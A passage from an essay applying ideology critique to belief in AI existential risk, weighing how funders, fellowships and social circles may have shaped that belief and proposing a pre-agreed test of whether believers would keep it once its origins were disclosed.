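Suppose the critic expected Ruth to give up (c), and after a month she still holds it. He could accept the result, or he could say that the fellowship affected her so deeply that she still can't see its influence. If she had given up (c), he would have said that she had seen through it. If he interprets answers this way, none could count against him, so he would learn nothing from questioning believers.

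Believers can protect themselves in the same way. When a colleague leaves the field and says she believed in the danger only because her friends did, those who remain can say she was exhausted or wanted to please her new employer. Both explanations are sometimes true, but if believers could always use them, no belief would fail the test.

In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, Rosen describes a Marxist argument with a similar fault. According to the argument, capitalist societies oppress their members, yet the members accept them, so the members must suffer from false consciousness that the society itself produced. Rosen replies that even if the societies are oppressive, none of the rest follows. He compares the oppressed to hostages held by a lone gunman. Together they could overpower him, but they cannot coordinate, so they obey without believing that he has any right to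 command them.

The corresponding argument about AI would be that because companies benefit from belief in AI risk and researchers hold that belief, the companies must have deluded them. Rosen's hostage example also suggests caution about inferring beliefs from conduct. An engineer may keep working on more powerful systems because she thinks her leaving would change nothing unless everybody left. Her staying doesn't show that she accepts (d), and a critic who assumed it did would be testing a belief she may not have.

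Rosen rejects the claim that societies generate the false beliefs they need in order to survive, for which he sees no good evidence. He doesn't object in principle to the idea of false consciousness, or to a critic's claim to know better than the person criticised. People make such judgements about themselves all the time, as when they decide that they were wrong to think something last year, but a critic who makes them about others has to justify them. Geuss's test doesn't depend on the claim about societies, but Rosen's objection to it does mean that a critic can't infer what caused AI risk belief from the fact that it suits the industry.

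The political theorist William Clare Roberts goes further. In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, he calls the standard account, that a false idea of their own interests keeps the oppressed from freeing themselves, "worthless". He declares the tradition that runs from Lenin through Georg Lukács to the Frankfurt School dead, and prefers theories of how institutions and everyday practices shape what people do. He also revisits Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer who thought that a tyrant's closest servants obey him for a share of the plunder. On this view, an engineer who stays for her shares needs no illusion about (d), and a critic of AI companies would learn more from contracts and promotion rules than from her beliefs.

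Roberts may be right about how companies keep their staff, but his argument does less damage to a test that only checks whether certain people would keep a certain belief, because such a test needs no theory of why the oppressed obey. It does require that people can change their minds for a reason. In *Marxism as Idealism*, a reply to Roberts, Suther (2024) argues that any politics of emancipation, including the one Roberts favours, has to assume that they can.

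A critic may still suspect that someone who keeps her belief is deceiving herself. Bevir suggests that the critic should first identify her motive, since people normally want their beliefs to be true and a self-deceiver must want some definite outcome even more. The critic should then point to conduct that makes little sense if she believes what she says. Suppose Ruth had kept (d) and insisted that her company should build the technology first, but also urged her younger brother not to work there and drafted a resignation letter every few months. She would resemble the politician who packs his bags while predicting victory. Her conduct would still be weak evidence, because she might think that the company treats its staff badly. If the critic can name neither a motive nor any such conduct, he should accept her answer.

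### Rules to fix in advance

Critics and believers will both be tempted to reinterpret answers they dislike, so they should agree on how to read the answers before anyone gives one. First, before believers learn where their view came from, someone should record their standards by asking which origins would lead them to give up a belief, using examples unrelated to AI. Otherwise a believer could decide, after hearing where her belief came from, that such origins had never bothered her.

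The disclosure should describe one origin, the evidence that it influenced this believer or people like her, and the weaknesses of that evidence. "Billionaires fund your field" is too vague. She might instead learn that the organisers of her fellowship left critical papers off the reading list, and that applicants who became more worried over the summer had mostly read nothing else on the subject. She should be able to explain this in her own words and say whether she accepts it. She should also know about the genetic fallacy, because if she drops the belief only because she commits that fallacy, the critic learns nothing about her reasons from her answer.

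Any waiting period after the disclosure will be somewhat arbitrary. A believer who answers the same day may be reacting out of shock or annoyance, while over a year a new job or new AI systems may change her mind for unrelated reasons. It would be reasonable to ask her on the day, after one month and after six months, and to treat the six-month answer as her verdict. The critic should not extend the period just because he hasn't got the answer he wants.

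A believer needs protection from whatever she could lose by answering either way. A researcher on a one-year grant needs to know that neither her funder nor her employer will see her answer. If giving up the belief would mean leaving her job, she also needs money, preferably from somebody with no stake in her answer, to live on while she looks for another. An academic whose department regards AI risk as a distraction may need protection if she keeps the belief. Nobody can guarantee that a believer's friends will still like her, but she can answer in private and decide later whom to tell.

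The following scheme would settle in advance what each response means:

| Response at the end of the waiting period | Result |
|---|---|
| She accepts the account of the origin and keeps the belief for a reason that meets her own standards | Pass |
| She accepts the account and keeps the belief, and nothing in the standards she gave beforehand counts against such an origin | Pass |
| She accepts the account and gives up the belief because she finds that she has no reason left for it | Failure |
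| She gives up the belief but says that she did so to avoid embarrassment or to end the argument | No verdict |
| She keeps the belief, although by the standards she gave beforehand she has no reason left for it | No verdict, reported separately as inconsistent |
| She disputes the account of the origin | No verdict |

Someone who disputes the account of where her belief came from doesn't think she has learned anything about the belief, so her reaction can't show what she would do if she had. The critic then needs better evidence about the origin. The inconsistent believer is harder to classify. The critic can fairly reproach her for breaking her own rules, but she has kept the belief, and he can't count it as failing the test just because she should have given it up.

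If the critic says that most people who hold (c) could not keep it once they knew its origin, he should also state beforehand what share of them would have to pass the test for him to withdraw the charge. Believers who take part should state beforehand how many failures would make them concede it.

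## Tracing how people came to believe in AI risk

Before a critic tells Ruth that a fellowship made her believe (c), he has to find out whether it did. If his account is wrong, her answer shows only how she reacts to a false story. He also has to decide what he is claiming, because "where did this belief come from?" can mean any of four questions:

- Where did the idea arise?
- How did it spread?
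- How did this particular person acquire it?
- What sustains it in her now?

How an idea arose and spread may have little to do with why a particular person believes it. Chess probably began in India and reached Europe through Persia and the Arab world, but that history doesn't explain why a particular person plays it today.

The test depends on the last two questions, because its first condition is that the origin caused or sustains the person's own belief. Most published evidence about AI risk belief bears on the first two questions.

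### Before there were donors

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

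So nobody can truthfully tell believers that billionaires invented (a). But these precedents prove less than believers sometimes suppose, because a believer today got the idea from Turing only if she read him or learned it from someone who had. Many came to it by a later and stranger route.

In the 1990s the Extropians ran an email list for transhumanists like themselves, who hoped that technology would let people overcome ageing and the limits of their intelligence. According to the philosopher Alice Crary's *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), the list included the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both did much to shape belief in AI risk. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that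 MIRI at first wanted to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and turned to the dangers in 2005 after its staff realised that a superintelligence might wipe people out. This counts against the view that the founders believed in the danger because they disliked the technology. However, people who think that they alone have noticed a catastrophe may enjoy the importance it gives them.

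Bostrom's contribution was partly about values. He coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, and in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that the future could hold so many people that reducing threats to it should come before other moral aims. This argument is an early version of (c) and later became central to longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future should weigh very heavily in what we do now.

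Yudkowsky's blogs gave rise to a community of "rationalists", who try to reason better and often put numbers on their beliefs. Many of them later mixed with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Oxford philosophers named effective altruism in 2011, but Crary argues that its roots in AI circles are older. She points out that Yudkowsky used the phrase in 2007, and that Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. She writes that Ord "would have been aware" of the connection. That is a reasonable guess about what he had read, but it does not show why he came to believe what he did.

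Claim (d) came later. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated aim of building AGI, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. The founders of OpenAI in 2015, and of Anthropic a few years later, presented their companies as safer or more beneficial ways of building the same technology. A critic who traces all belief in AI risk to the Extropians would therefore be wrong about (a) and roughly right about (c), and would date (d) too early.

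He should also check his dates, since a believer who spots a mistake has a reason to dispute the rest. Campos and Schiff date the founding of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to 2003 and his book *Superintelligence* to 2013. Crary gives the correct years, 2005 and 2014.

### Counting the money

Large donations began in about 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million that year to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit working on risks from advanced AI, and the backers of OpenAI announced $1 billion for what was then a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, also dates its AI work to 2015. It made AI safety a priority area in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours declared AI the world's most pressing problem the same year.

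Cryptocurrency then brought in new donors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave FLI about $650 million in 2021. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the exchange FTX, committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, according to Crary's earlier essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. These sums were for building effective altruism's own institutions, so not all of the money can be counted as spending on AI. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

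OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and AI risk became a topic of public discussion. In 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google so he could speak about the dangers. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it.

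Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The table combines Campos and Schiff's total for the organisation's early years, which they took from its records, with later figures from Coefficient Giving's own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | $330 million | Grants on extreme AI risk, including research, training, fellowships and conferences |
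| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | The same, with $352 million committed in August alone |

The later rows do not mention policy work, which the organisation also supports. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives much smaller numbers for the grants of its technical AI safety team alone, at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. A critic and a defender could both correctly quote figures for the same year that differ by a factor of more than two.

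Most figures for the other funders are estimates. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 11 funders, and its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The compiler warns that some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total and just over half of the 2026 total. The bulletin's estimate of $350 million from Longview in 2026 is double the figure for the first half of the year.

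Companies and governments now donate too. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in this area in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute backs a fund for alignment research together with its Canadian counterpart, companies and philanthropists. Much more money may follow. *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (Pirate Wires, August 2026), a hostile article, estimates that the shares people at OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to philanthropy would be worth well over $100 billion if the companies went public at high enough prices.

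The best-known outside tally of effective altruist spending on AI risk comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of AI "doomers". One of her totals was about $500 million, and another was $883 million. In a later post on X, which *Test Information Space* reproduces, she wrote that both had left out $665 million belonging to FLI and that the true sums were nearer $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Fortune (2025) gives her figure as more than $1 billion.

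Half a billion seems about right for the years up to 2023. Open Philanthropy alone accounts for $330 million, and Musk, FTX and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, among others, could plausibly have supplied the rest. As a total to date, it is far too low. If the rows of the table are comparable, Coefficient Giving had committed about $850 million by the end of 2025, and its grants in August 2026 alone would take that to $1.2 billion. So "more than $1 billion" is correct even without FLI. Adding FLI's $665 million is more doubtful, because unspent money has not yet paid for any persuasion. If FLI grants that money to others and the tally includes those grants too, it counts the same dollars twice.

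None of these totals measures spending on persuasion. Weiss-Blatt describes a network of groups that campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium, but the money also pays for computing time and researchers' salaries. For instance, Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures how fast AI is progressing. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes the opposite simplification. It describes $336 million from Open Philanthropy as money for alignment research, but much of it went on training and recruiting people.

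### What the critics have shown

The best-known genealogy comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 article they gave the name TESCREAL to a bundle of seven outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI), cosmism (the hope that humanity will spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the summary in Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, from which they think it inherited its idea of intelligence. They also compare it to a religion with a paradise and an apocalypse. On this account, the same people promise utopia through AI and warn of extinction by it, because a technology that could remake the cosmos could also destroy us.

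Their evidence is mainly texts, organisations and people that link one outlook to the next. Some of the links are solid. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist organiser before he wrote about existential risk. But this evidence is about where the ideas arose. A student who has never heard of the Extropians may be dismayed to learn about them and still find that nothing she relied on in forming her view came from them.

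In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, Brennan accepts that many arguments in Silicon Valley rest on shared, unspoken premises, but denies that these premises form a single ideology. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan compares the premises to liberal democracy, which Republicans and Democrats both take for granted while disagreeing about nearly everything else. For example, Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the TESCREAL bundle, but Yudkowsky thinks AI research should stop because it will probably kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it has blood on their hands.

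This example weakens the genealogy more than Brennan suggests. If the bundle produced both men's views, it cannot explain why Yudkowsky believes in the danger and Andreessen does not. It might explain why both find superhuman AI easy to imagine.

Brennan also argues that the disagreement is really about facts. On this view, whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten extinction within 30 years, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That seems too strong for (c). As Bristow and colleagues noted, some disagreement over priorities would remain even if people agreed on the odds, and "Astronomical Waste" gives a reason to favour preventing extinction even when the odds are low.

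Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues asked a question closer to the one Geuss's test depends on. They studied AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with its own methods, vocabulary and standards of evidence, and looked at four places where it works: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice on a career in it, and win a prize for a paper judged by people from the same forum. This account describes how a person could acquire the belief and what might sustain it. But other research fields also train, advise and reward their own members, and the study did not measure how many people in the AI safety community would have believed in AI risk without it.

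Crary's criticism comes closest to ideology critique in the Frankfurt School's sense. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* she argued that longtermism owes its success to its compatibility with existing economic arrangements, not to the quality of its moral thinking. In her view, it directs attention to threats that the rich can address without giving up the practices that made them rich. She applied the argument to AI companies in a 2026 talk, saying that longtermism lets them present a race to build AGI as philanthropy and treat the harms they cause now as minor. Its history, she says, shows how "money gives immensely damaging ideas a foothold with the public". She notes that the thinkers whom technology leaders praise tend to work at institutes that technology billionaires fund.

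Loi and colleagues explain why the outlook would suit a company. Worrying about superintelligence costs the company nothing if superintelligence never arrives or stays under control, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Rules against discrimination or limits on energy use, however, would cost the company money next year.

This is a plausible account of what longtermism does for companies, and it makes (c) and (d) good candidates for a functional defect. But it faces Rosen's objection if it is meant to explain why people believe in longtermism, since an idea can suit the powerful without their having caused anyone to hold it. The companies' interests are also less simple than Loi and colleagues suggest. Some believers in (a) call for a halt to the companies' main business, which would cost the companies far more than an audit for bias. Crary has separate philosophical arguments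 against longtermism, including that its abstract way of adding up wellbeing hides historical injustice. If those arguments are right, they are reasons to doubt (c) regardless of who funded it.

### Did the money persuade anyone?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a fellowship on AI risk and 300 of them already hold (a). The organisers admit 50 people and, because they want committed fellows, choose 45 of them from the 300. Nobody changes their mind during the fellowship, so a critic who surveys the fellows at the end will find that 90% hold (a), compared with 30% of applicants. That difference makes it look as if the fellowship persuaded people of (a).

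This kind of selection is strong in the real field. MATS, a training programme that Open Philanthropy first supported in 2019 with $250,000, had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS admits between 4% and 7% of applicants, and that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Applicants select themselves before MATS chooses among them, since few people apply for months of training on a problem they don't think is real. Funders choose their own staff in a similar way. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, promises applicants colleagues who are "all working toward common goals".

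Belief can also come before the money. Donors such as Musk and Tallinn gave because they were already worried, and the next wave of donors may do the same. Pirate Wires reports that over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down. If they give away their shares to reduce AI risk, their belief will have caused the donations, though their shares could still have influenced what they think about (d).

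Rapid progress in AI could also have made people more worried and donors more generous, even if neither influenced the other. Coefficient Giving cites that progress as a main reason for spending faster. Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Grants could explain that growth, but so could ChatGPT. We also can't infer researchers' beliefs from these papers, because someone can study how to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

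Still, some of this money is meant to change minds, and it would be odd if so much of it had changed none. Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* offers money for projects that include community building and communication. The organisation recently gave $10 million to the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Those mathematicians are not yet part of the milieu, so if they come to hold (a) at the institute, selection will be a weaker explanation.

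The public is even further removed from the funders. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at news organisations such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that Tarbell's own money comes from Open Philanthropy, FLI and similar donors. A reader who forms her view of AI from one of those reporters probably doesn't know this. She is like the villagers who didn't know that the mine controlled their newspaper, except that they had only one newspaper and she can read a dozen others. The Examiner's review shows that donors pay for some of the coverage, but not whether the reporters would have written differently without them or whether any reader changed her mind.

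Money can also affect belief by keeping doubters quiet, even if nobody adopts a belief for money. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico report on Washington, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who complained of "having that messaging constantly in your face" and said that policymakers had skipped the question of whether the risk exists. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. If others with similar doubts say nothing for the same reason, their colleagues will hear fewer objections than people have, and may take the silence for agreement.

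Separating selection from persuasion requires knowing what people believed before they were funded. A fellowship could compare the applicants it barely admitted with those it barely rejected, who should have started with similar views. If the admitted group became much more worried about AI over the following year than the rejected group, the programme would probably be the cause. MATS and similar programmes have the application forms needed for this comparison, but none seems to have published one.

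### Karnofsky and Bengio

Without such data, individual histories are some help, and two of the best documented are Holden Karnofsky's and Yoshua Bengio's.

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, and worked among effective altruists from the movement's early days. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and advised against donating to it. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger, and he built Open Philanthropy's programme on it. In an essay that year on issues he had reconsidered, he partly credited people in effective altruist circles. Two researchers who advised him on AI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also his friends. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that both men worked there and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister.

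This is a very clear case of a milieu. But Karnofsky had known the arguments, and some of the people who made them, for years before he accepted them, so exposure alone did not convince him. Since he also knew whom he lived with, a critic applying the test would have to show that those friendships influenced his judgement more than he realised, and the disclosure does not show that.

The history of a colleague, Alexander Berger, suggests that a social circle's influence has limits. Berger, now the chief executive, worked mostly on global health for Open Philanthropy while its AI programme grew around him. In his 2025 letter he writes that he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he had half-expected progress to slow, and he credits his change of view to measurements showing that it had not. He might be mistaken about his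 reasons, and someone who directs this much money to AI safety has a motive to think that evidence persuaded him, but years of contact with believers had still left him unconvinced.

Bengio came to the belief from university research. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. By his own account, he had come across the arguments well before 2023, including in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. ChatGPT made him think it might be close. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and wrote later that year about how hard it is for a researcher to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. He therefore seems to have had a motive to reject the belief, whereas the founder of a safety institute gains a purpose from holding it.

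Bengio did have some links to the donors, though. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for research on AI risk, and it also helped fund Russell's research centre at Berkeley, so donors' money may have helped to keep him exposed to the arguments. But the grant came about six years before he changed his mind, while ChatGPT came out only a few months before. Since 2025, Open Philanthropy, FLI and Tallinn have been among the backers of LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. A critic who suspects that money now sustains Bengio's belief needs evidence from 2025 onwards, and that evidence cannot explain why he came to believe in the first place.

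Hinton changed his mind at almost the same time. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One reason he gave was that copies of a digital system can share what each of them learns, which brains cannot do. His account doesn't mention a grant, and he gave up a job at Google to speak freely.

These two histories count against any claim that people hold (a) only because of the donors' milieu. They do not show that seeing new AI systems is enough to convince an informed person, since LeCun saw the same systems and remained unworried. Bengio and Hinton are also unrepresentative of the thousands of people who work in AI safety, most of whom were much younger and less established when they first heard the idea.

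Surveys have not yet filled this gap. The research group Rethink Priorities regularly asks effective altruists how they first heard of effective altruism, and personal contacts and 80,000 Hours are among the most common answers. These answers fit the critics' picture of a belief that spreads through friends and funded organisations, but they are about how people found the movement, not how they came to believe in AI risk. Many people join to give money for malaria nets and learn about AI risk afterwards, while others worry about AI first and find the movement through that concern. The survey also misses believers who never joined. Nobody seems to have published a survey of a broad sample of believers that covers how they first heard of AI risk, whether they were already worried before any funded programme reached them, and what they would now give as their main reason for believing in it.

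A critic could truthfully tell Ruth now that one grantmaker has supplied most of her field's philanthropic money, and that fellowships like hers mostly choose people who are already interested. But he couldn't tell her that this is why she believes (c) without seeing her application form, which might show what she believed before the fellowship.

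## What believers did when the origins became public

Ruth could have looked up most of what the critic can truthfully tell her. If she still believes even though she already knows who funded her field and how she came to join it, he has nothing new to tell her, and the simple version of his charge fails.

### What believers already know

Believers themselves publish many of the facts about funding. Coefficient Giving lists grants on its website, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 of them for AI safety in 2025. The bulletin is meant for people who want a grant, a job in grantmaking or somewhere to donate.

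Believers also discuss whose opinions they follow. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a rationalist forum, answered a survey about whom they deferred to on the timing of human-level AI. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not be typical, but the survey shows that some believers were examining their community's influence on them before FTX collapsed.

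Believers know less about the details. The bulletin's compiler admits knowing little about the funding landscape before starting work on it, and could not find a total for Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. In late 2024 an Open Philanthropy official complained that rationalists and effective altruists increasingly misunderstood what the organisation funded. In the same discussion, the official confirmed that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. So a believer could have known who funded her field without knowing which projects those funders were unwilling to support.

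The critic can also reply that someone can know a fact without recognising it as the cause of their own belief. A man may know that he votes for the party his parents always voted for, without thinking that he does so because of them.

Some believers have come to suspect that their views were less independent than they had thought. In the comments on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a reader warned that people who hear a technical reason for expecting AI soon may think the reason persuaded them, when they have only deferred to the speaker. Sam Clarke, who helped run the deference survey, replied that he had often done something like this. After seeing the survey's results, one respondent suspected that their supposedly independent view came largely from picking up the beliefs of a group they spent time in, and said they would give the leading forecasts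 less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. The respondent's belief about *when* AI will arrive comes close to failing Geuss's test, though they did not say that they had given up their estimate.

The critic's reply is right about some people, but he can't use it to explain away every informed believer. He should pick something specific that an unaware believer would get wrong. For example, before showing Ruth the records, he could ask her to guess what share of her fellowship's applicants were already worried about AI and how far the summer changed her own view. If her guesses are about right, he should accept that she was aware of the influence.

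Since 2022, large numbers of people have heard about the origins of AI risk belief through three waves of publicity. Each wave is a rough natural experiment, since nobody arranged it for research but we can compare people before and after it.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The news reached both effective altruists and the general public, and it drew attention to how close Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement, had been to its leaders. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary recounts that William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, had known Bankman-Fried since 2012. MacAskill had advised him, then a student, to earn money to give away, and later became an adviser to FTX's Future Fund. Journalists wrote that the movement had indulged its donors' fantasies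 and ignored where their money came from. Crary thinks this criticism is right but incomplete.

The scandal revealed that a donor had stolen his customers' money, which doesn't explain how any researcher came to think that AI is dangerous. The Future Fund had opened only that February, so its grants cannot explain why anyone believed in the danger before then. The scandal could still matter to someone who held (b) or (c) because she trusted the movement's leaders. If they had misjudged Bankman-Fried so badly, she might wonder whether they had misjudged AI too.

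In December 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 effective altruists about FTX's collapse, with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations respondents were rating. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. The crisis gave 58% concerns about the movement's central organisations, but only 25% had concerns about its principles or philosophy. The question about principles comes closest to measuring belief in AI risk, but people could doubt the principles without reconsidering AI risk, or the reverse.

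Respondents who gave more priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, had fewer concerns on each of these questions. The answers fit both what a believer might say, that these respondents' reasons never depended on the leaders, and what a critic might say, that they were too loyal to see the problem.

A year later, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported that satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important reason and 16% named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. The second group had stayed in the community, or at least kept answering its surveys, while rejecting something like (c). Leaving a movement also differs from giving up a belief, since 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still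 promoting its projects or ideas, but only 6% had permanently stopped promoting them.

People can be dissatisfied with a movement and still believe in AI risk, and neither survey asked directly whether anyone had changed their mind about the danger. The movement's regular survey comes closer because it asks how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers about 3,000 respondents from 2022, reports that the rating for AI risk had been rising since 2019. That survey is an imperfect baseline because it opened before FTX collapsed and closed on 1 January 2023. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which has about 1,850 respondents, reports that the rating had risen again. AI risk shared first place with global health and poverty, and around 70% of respondents called it a top or near-top priority.

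These figures are evidence against the idea that the scandal destroyed belief in AI risk among people who stayed. They don't show that the scandal had no effect, because ChatGPT came out in the same month. The scandal could have made some people less worried about AI while the new systems made others more worried, and the average would show only the net result. The ratings also measure priority, so someone could raise her rating because she thinks the problem has become easier to work on, even if she thinks catastrophe is no more likely.

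The collapse also removed a large donor. If effective altruists rated AI risk highly mainly because there was money for it, their rating should have fallen when some of that money disappeared. Pedersen and Moss suggest that the loss of funds may have affected how people rated causes, but AI risk and animal welfare were the only two causes whose ratings rose after 2022. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between money and belief, because Open Philanthropy continued to fund AI safety.

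### Publicity for the TESCREAL critique

In 2023 and 2024 critics drew attention to the history of the ideas. Early in 2023 Émile Torres revealed a 1996 email in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised. In April 2024 his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed, and Gebru and Torres published their article tracing the TESCREAL bundle to eugenics.

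In a post about the closure that spring, the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who teaches a course on existential risk, quoted Guardian reports that Open Philanthropy had given the institute £13.3 million in 2018, and that Torres understood the email to have been the last straw for Oxford's philosophy department. Drezner himself attributes longtermism's success to money. Few organised groups campaign about distant catastrophes, so the few people willing to spend on the subject have an outsized influence, and in his view these have been rich men who read bad science fiction. Drezner accepts much of the critics' history but still takes the subject seriously. He thinks it is reasonable to consider future generations, and he wants other foundations to pay for better work on existential risk.

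The publicity reached newspaper readers who had never heard of Bostrom and effective altruists who had read him for years. Many of the effective altruists had learned about AI risk from his work, so for them the publicity came closer to disclosing the origins of their belief than the FTX scandal had. However, his argument that a superintelligence could escape human control does not depend on his views about race. Readers who had worked through the argument could keep (a), but those who had trusted his judgement had a reason to reconsider it.

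In the regular 2022 survey, 46% of respondents agreed that our effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. By the 2024 survey, average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while the rating for AI risk had risen. The critique might have persuaded a few people to give up longtermism, but neither survey included a question about whether respondents had come across it. The FTX scandal might have had the same effect, and a change this small could also come from a change in who answered.

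People may also have found a different reason to worry about AI. A reader commenting on the 2024 results pointed out that many effective altruists expect AI to be dangerous within ten years, so they can worry about it for the sake of people already alive. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI risk highly also wanted much more money to go to longtermist causes and were more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most. The funding preference is weak evidence, because the questionnaire's "longtermist" category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, and anyone worried about AI would have put it there. The agreement is better evidence that longtermism still matters to many of them. But if someone's reasons have changed, the critics' history can show her only what first caused her belief, not what sustains it now.

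### Political attacks on the funding

In 2025 and 2026 AI safety funding became a political issue in the United States. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would favour it. OpenAI, which Musk was suing, sent subpoenas demanding funding information from several non-profits that had criticised it. The hostile Pirate Wires article about AI company employees' pledged shares followed in August 2026.

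Believers probably learned less from the attacks than voters and politicians did, because funders had already published many of the grants. The attackers also had interests of their own, and a researcher who hears from a political opponent that billionaires bought her opinions can easily dismiss the account because of its source. Her dismissal would not show whether her view passes Geuss's test.

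Some people under attack distanced themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Karnofsky's wife, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". But Anthropic continued to warn about catastrophic risks from AI, so her remark about the label is weak evidence of what she believes.

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked believers the same questions before and after these attacks. The nearest thing is a February 2026 poll taken before a small meeting for leaders in the field. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Many of them therefore still held (b) at the 10% mark after months of attacks, but without an earlier poll of the same people we can't tell whether their estimates had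 changed.

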